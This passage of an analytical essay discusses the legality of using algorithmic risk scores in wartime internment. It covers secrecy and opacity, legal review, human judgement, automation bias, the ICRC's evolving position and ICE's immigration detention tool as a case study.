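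He is no better off than a man scored by a neural network. The third premise rules out this notice too, so the argument is about withheld reasons, whatever produced the score. Buying an "explainable" model would not satisfy it if the authority withheld the explanation.

The simple system does have the advantage that each point corresponds to an alleged fact, so the authority could disclose the gist of it ("we believe you were in contact with a local commander in the spring") without revealing the intercept. A board with access to the secret file could also check whether the telephone was the detainee's. With a complex model there may be no short list of facts to summarise or check.

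### What the review body needs

A review body has to verify the reasons for detention, so it needs to see more than the detainee does. In her Lieber Institute post, Pejic says that the body must be independent and impartial and that the detainee should attend in person. Members with security clearance can read intercepts that the detainee cannot, and a well-drafted contract can oblige the vendor to answer their questions. Complexity is harder to overcome than secrecy, because even full access to a neural network's code and internal values might not enable the body to say why a detainee scored highly. It would then have to return to the underlying file and decide whether the facts made internment necessary.

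At later reviews, the board also needs to know which version of the model produced each score, because otherwise it could mistake the effects of retraining for a change in the detainee. It needs the tool's error rates too, preferably for people from the same area and armed group.

Articles 43 and 78 do not expressly grant a right to this information. The EJIL: Talk! post describes the treaty rules on internment procedure as sparse and says that states need to elaborate them, which their military manuals generally do badly or not at all. According to the ICRC's *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflicts* (2025), states must ensure that mechanisms for reviewing internment are available. Peacetime would also be the best time to settle the board's access to software, because a board that asks for the vendor's documentation after the military has signed the contract and thousands of detainees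 have arrived will have much less leverage.

### Two meanings of "double black box"

Deeks used the phrase "double black box" in 2018 for opaque algorithms used in military operations that are themselves largely secret. Her main concern was oversight by the public, Congress and the courts. Hackett and Comninos use almost the same phrase for the internee's situation. The detaining authority cannot fully understand why its tool recommended internment, and it may also withhold some of what it does know on grounds of military necessity and confidentiality.

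A measure that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the other. A congressional committee could receive a secret briefing on a tool's design and test results while the internee learns nothing. An authority could also show an internee all the evidence against him without telling the public that it used such software.

Deeks proposes that the military explain publicly why it uses predictive algorithms, what they cost, which legal rules apply, and how it tests its data and guards against bias. Specific data, predictions and operations would stay secret. Her model is the US government, whose secrecy about detention and interrogation after the September 11 attacks damaged its reputation and its cooperation with allies. Officials later set out the legal basis for its operations in speeches and, in 2016, a 66-page report. Deeks argues that similar openness about algorithms would bring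 in expertise from other departments, allied governments and outside computer scientists.

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Deeks calls for "radical transparency" and proposes a statute to restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, welcomes the proposals but warns that public explanations could be boilerplate. Deeks cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of good practice, but Patel objects that its 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate" or saying who defines it.

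A detainee might learn from a candid policy that the military uses risk scores, how it tests them and which legal standard it applies, but he would still not know why his own score was high. The policy could help him indirectly, because a lawyer who knows that a tool exists can ask whether it played a part in the case. It would help more if it included a binding promise, such as not to intern anyone on the basis of a score that the authority cannot explain to him. Deeks does not go that far. She thinks detainees might glean "some limited information" about why an algorithm reached its result, but considers extensive transparency highly unlikely.

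### Legal review before use

A government lawyer who vets a tool before deployment can, in principle, stop an unsuitable one before it affects anyone. The lawyer needs to know where the training data came from and what the score measures. Deeks contrasts a model that predicts an "imperative threat to security" with one that predicts a "scintilla of a threat". Their outputs might look identical, but only the first targets the legal standard. Patel reports Deeks's more recent warning that government lawyers will struggle to trace training data, especially when private contractors do the training. Companies may also misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing their data and algorithms.

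It is less clear whether the law requires such a review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and software that scores detainees does not fit easily into any of these categories. The ICRC takes two slightly different positions in its April 2025 submission. In the main text, it says that states "should" conduct legal reviews of AI systems used in detention operations. In the annex, it says that states "must" review decision-support systems that form part of weapon systems or of the process for using them, but only that they "should consider" reviewing other systems involved in decisions to use force, detain or intern, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice".

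Hackett and Comninos make a stronger claim based on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. They argue that a state cannot possibly ensure this for a new detention technology without a legal review. The annex cites the same article in a footnote, and the words "at a minimum" allow for a legal duty, but the ICRC does not assert one there.

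Common Article 1 requires states to ensure respect for the Conventions but does not specify a procedure for doing so. A state could say that it meets this duty through training, orders and inspections. According to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Convention says that states must ensure that the technology they use to watch internees complies with the Convention. This duty also specifies no procedure, and it covers surveillance inside the camp, not the decision to intern.

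In practice, though, Hackett and Comninos's argument is hard to rebut. Training and orders cannot reveal that a tool applies the wrong legal standard or produces no usable reasons. Someone has to compare its output with Articles 42, 43 and 78, and that comparison is a legal review whatever the state calls it. The reviewing lawyer could start by asking the developer to draft the notice that the detainee in an old case would have received. If the draft contained only a score, the lawyer might still approve using the tool to generate leads, but not using its score as a ground for internment.

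## Human judgement and the limits of a human in the loop

Even an accurate and explainable tool would leave open who should make the decision. The ICRC states in section 5.1 of its 2019 paper that AI must "augment human decision-makers, not replace them". It admits that this creates a tension, since developers build these systems to do work that people would otherwise do.

### The legal and ethical arguments

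The ICRC bases its legal argument on the fact that the rules of IHL are addressed to humans, who comply with them or break them and who answer for violations. It concludes that combatants cannot transfer to a machine the judgements these rules require.

That conclusion seems to need a further premise, probably that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a judgement only if he had a real opportunity to make it. Without that premise, an officer could in principle answer for a decision that software had made, just as an army can hold a commander responsible for relying on a bad map without expecting him to draw his own. An officer who signs hundreds of machine-written internment orders in a day has no real opportunity to judge each case.

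The rules the ICRC examines in this part of the paper all concern attacks. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. The ICRC only tentatively extends the argument to detention.

The extension is plausible but not automatic. Articles 42 and 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention do not specify which individual must judge whether internment is necessary, so a government could claim that it may organise the decision as it likes. But the Convention's review procedure is hard to reconcile with a decision that no person has made. Hackett and Comninos state the principle more broadly, writing that in the ICRC's view IHL requires humans to make legal determinations because it places obligations on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent.

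The practical case for human judgement may be stronger in detention than in combat, because a decision on long-term internment can usually wait until someone has read the file and spoken to the detainee, while a soldier under fire may have only seconds to act.

The ICRC bases its ethical argument on humanity, moral responsibility, human dignity and the public conscience. It developed this argument to address the use of force and suggests that it may apply more widely. Some of the most relevant support it cites comes from technology companies. Google says that society will sometimes want a human to make the final decision "no matter how accurate" the system is, and Microsoft calls for meaningful human review where facial recognition might impinge on someone's personal freedom.

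The ethical argument would therefore apply even if software predicted threats better than any officer could. Many practical worries about errors would fade, but letting a machine imprison a person might still be an affront to his dignity. However, this reasoning does not bind states the way a treaty does, and company principles do not bind them at all.

### Individual decisions and statistical predictions

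A model derives a person's risk score from earlier cases, so the score depends on what other people did. McGregor, writing from a human rights perspective, objects that algorithms find correlations rather than causes, and that their outputs describe groups but don't establish anything about a particular member. Both IHL and human rights law require individual decisions on detention and release. McGregor and her co-authors conclude that leaving detention decisions entirely to an algorithm would violate human rights law. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes the related argument that using population-level predictions in courts is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

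Deeks heard a version of this objection from a judge. She accepts that it applies to security detention, because IHL allows a state to detain someone only on the basis of their own activities. But she does not think it should stop all work on detention algorithms, and she offers three replies.

One reply is that a military might reasonably use a tool that had proved more reliable than the alternatives, even if its predictions were statistical. A hypothetical case shows the limits of this reply. Suppose troops capture 100 men in a compound, and intelligence establishes that 80 of them took part in an attack, but not which 80. Each man is 80% likely to be an attacker. If the detaining authority interned all 100 on that basis, it would hold 20 harmless men because of where they were, and it would have no specific allegation against anyone. A witness who identified one man as a gunman might be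 no more reliable than the 80% figure, but his evidence would be about that man, who could dispute it.

Deeks adds that the tool may recommend release, and her argument is stronger here. The law requires individual grounds for interning someone but not for releasing him. A statistical prediction could therefore justify releasing a detainee even when it could not justify keeping him.

She also expects officials to treat the algorithm as a guide, so they could still consider something the software missed, such as a detainee's remorse. This reply depends on officials departing from the score when they have reason to, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

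Her remaining reply is that judges also generalise from people they have seen before. This is true, and it weakens McGregor's complaint about correlation, since intelligence analysts rely on correlations too. The more useful distinction may be between the kinds of facts that go into a prediction. In the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), a section on detention by non-state armed groups lists grounds that cannot by themselves make someone an imperative security threat. They include:

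- belonging to the same family as an enemy fighter;
- sharing the enemy's religion or ideology;
- living in territory the enemy controls;
- giving the enemy food or medical care.

Several of these facts are easy to record and may well correlate with fighting, so a model would tend to use them. It could give a high score to a man who had done nothing, because of where he lived and who his cousin was. A score based on his own conduct, such as storing weapons or carrying messages, would come much closer to an individual assessment, although the board would still have to establish that he had done these things.

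### Turning vague standards into code

Before a model can predict whether there are "imperative reasons of security" for interning someone, a developer has to define them in terms a computer can process. One possible definition is "will take part in an attack within twelve months". It omits a man who recruits fighters but never takes part in an attack. It also treats throwing a stone and planting a bomb as the same outcome, unless the developer adds a scale of harm.

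Venkatasubramanian (2019) explains why this difficulty is hard to avoid. Lawyers often leave terms vague on purpose, so that decision-makers can consider context and defend their judgement later, but models "need precision in order to be built". He fears that designers will settle for "illusory precision", in which programmers make arbitrary choices and others then describe the system as following the legal standard. His examples are the rules on attacks, but the detention terms "absolutely necessary" and "imperative" are just as open to interpretation.

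In her Lieber Institute post, Pejic applies his argument to the treatment of detainees. She doubts that developers could train an algorithm on "humane treatment", a concept she calls "vague by design", because whether treatment is humane depends on context. She also insists that any AI system influencing an internment decision must be able to apply the legal standards and should not recommend detention without very high confidence. Requiring such confidence would reduce false positives, but it would not settle what the system should be confident about.

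Venkatasubramanian also points out that the guidelines on detainees set out a detailed process, on the assumption that an authority that follows it will treat people fairly. Computer scientists instead judge software by its results, usually against past cases that somebody has labelled right or wrong. A tool could therefore do well on such a test by agreeing with the review boards in 95% of past cases, without giving any detainee a hearing.

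Deeks suggests that designing an algorithm could help a military clarify its policy goals and its interpretation of the law, because it would have to be precise. It would have to decide, for example, how much risk to accept when releasing people. Lawyers can criticise a written definition, but without one, each board might apply a different definition without saying so. A military could gain much of this benefit, however, by issuing written guidance to its boards, without scoring anyone.

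### Whether a human decision-maker is a safeguard

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes human oversight as central to global efforts to regulate government algorithms. The ICRC also relies on human oversight, but warns in the 2019 paper that human control will not be enough by itself. It lists four problems, drawn from its earlier work on autonomous weapons.

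Poor situational awareness means the person knows too little about the system's state when they have to intervene. For instance, a board member might not realise that the database had received no new records from a detainee's district for six months.

The person may also have too little time. In detention, the cause would usually be the number of cases rather than the speed of events. If each of the 26,000 detainees in Iraq in 2007 had received two reviews a year, ten boards sitting eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have had about 23 minutes per review to read the file, hear the detainee through an interpreter and reach a decision. The ICRC suggests that designers may need to make systems work at "human speed", but a detaining authority with a backlog would probably want the software in order to go faster.

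Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The ICRC wrote in its April 2025 submission that this tendency is especially strong under pressure or stress. Another risk is the "moral buffer", where people shift responsibility to the system. For example, an officer may sign an internment order while feeling that the software made the decision.

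McGregor adds that officials may hesitate to release someone whom a tool has flagged because, if he later took part in an attack, the file would show that they had ignored a warning. If they kept a harmless man in detention, his detention would prevent anyone from discovering the mistake. An official could therefore distrust the software and still follow it, so training officials to understand automation bias would not remove this incentive.

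People have told McGregor that soldiers would be less deferential than civilian judges because they are used to risk. She replies that these would still be high-risk decisions, and that a military judge may be unable to understand the intelligence behind a score. Experience of danger also probably doesn't prepare someone for blame. An officer who is calm under fire may still worry about explaining to his superiors why he released a man rated "high risk". McGregor sensibly recommends testing how military officials behave.

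Studies of civilian judges suggest that people do not always defer to an algorithm's recommendations. In one group of bail cases, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges rejected 57% of recommendations to divert offenders and 27% of recommendations against diversion. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) contrasts such results with the behaviour of American immigration officers, who are a closer comparison for a military because they work in a hierarchy and lack a judge's independence.

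### The US immigration tool

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated system, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whom to detain and whom to release. Evans and Koulish (2020) say in *Manipulating Risk* that they were the first to obtain access to its algorithm and make its method public. By then, ICE had been using the system for about eight years and was detaining more than 350,000 people a year.

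The plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a New York lawsuit, said the system could originally recommend four outcomes: detention without bond, release on bond, release without payment, or referral to a supervisor. They alleged that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the remaining release recommendation in 2017. Judge Hellerstein summarised their account in his 2020 opinion.

Hausman studied the second change, which took effect on 5 June 2017 and limited the tool to recommending either detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also cut the rate of referrals by two-thirds, so the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change. The people ICE arrested in those two periods should have been similar, so a sudden jump in detentions would suggest that the software caused it.

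After ICE changed its software, the share of people it released fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now made many more detention recommendations, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release. The agency had changed the outcome for many people by changing its software, even though an official still decided each case.

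The officers almost never overrode recommendations to detain, but before the change they had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time. Hausman knows of no other setting in which judges behaved this way, and he suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain it. Their behaviour looks more like a preference for the choice that is safer from the official's point of view than like general trust in machines, as McGregor's argument would predict.

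This is a problem for the most attractive military use of risk scores, the early release of harmless detainees. Officials who behaved like the ICE officers would follow the tool when it recommended detention and often ignore it when it recommended release. Deeks's default rule in favour of releasing low-scoring detainees would help, because anyone who wanted to keep holding them would have to explain why.

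ICE seems to have placed the burden of justification on release rather than detention. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a 2024 report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, which found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3%. Auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found insufficient justification in 190. The low release rate does not prove automation bias, since officers may have agreed with many of the recommendations on the merits. But detention becomes the easier choice if officials have to explain why they rejected a recommendation to detain but not why they followed one.

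The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to restore individual decisions. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a blanket policy of refusing release. By their figures, the office had released nearly half of the people rated low-risk in 2013 and 2014, but only around 2% between mid-2017 and September 2019. The government denied having such a policy. Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in March 2020. In a filing that December, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the plaintiffs said that ICE was still using the modified tool and that ICE's witness could not identify any substantive practice the agency had changed to comply.

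Immigration detention has different legal grounds from internment, and ICE's officers were not working in a war. Hausman also could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. But a military could similarly change its detention practice by lowering the threshold for "high risk". The law and the board's written instructions would stay the same, and a person would still sign every order. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. In wartime, a change to the threshold should at least need the same approval as a new detention order, and the review boards should know about it.

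### The ICRC's position since 2019

The ICRC has become firmer about detention since its 2019 paper. In its 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL, it accepted that technology under robust human oversight can help detaining authorities comply with the law. But it said that, for technology to have that effect, they "must maintain a substantial degree of direct control over detention operations".

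The report also gives a practical reason for keeping people involved. Authorities that step back from direct contact with detainees lose information they need for good and timely decisions. Contact also builds trust and helps staff notice problems early and keep order without force. This argument is mainly about running a detention facility, but it applies to reviews as well. A board member who has only the score and the file has little basis for disagreeing with the software, and questioning the detainee may provide information the model lacked.

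In its April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that authorities must retain this direct contact. The annex states that decisions about whether and for how long to deprive someone of liberty "can only properly be made by human authorities", who must also consider circumstances such as age and health. Its guiding principle calls for human control over decisions that endanger "life, liberty, and dignity", so it now expressly covers detention.

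This goes well beyond the 2019 wording but is still a recommendation. The annex deals mainly with the use of force, and the word "likewise" links the sentence on detention to that discussion. As in 2019, the ICRC asks for new international limits on autonomous weapons but not on detention. Its position excludes automated decisions but allows software to advise the human authorities, and it does not specify how much influence a score may have.

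In the ICRC's 2025 *UN Security Council* statement, its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, warned that the speed and scale of systems recommending targets or detentions, together with automation bias, might reduce the human user to "simple rubber-stamping". She also spoke of the "Kafkaesque scenario" of algorithms making detention decisions, but did not cite a case of this happening.

Governments have paid less attention to the subject. The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. Their concerns included excessive trust in AI, automation bias among poorly trained operators, and the loss of human control, especially over the use of force. That summary does not mention detention.
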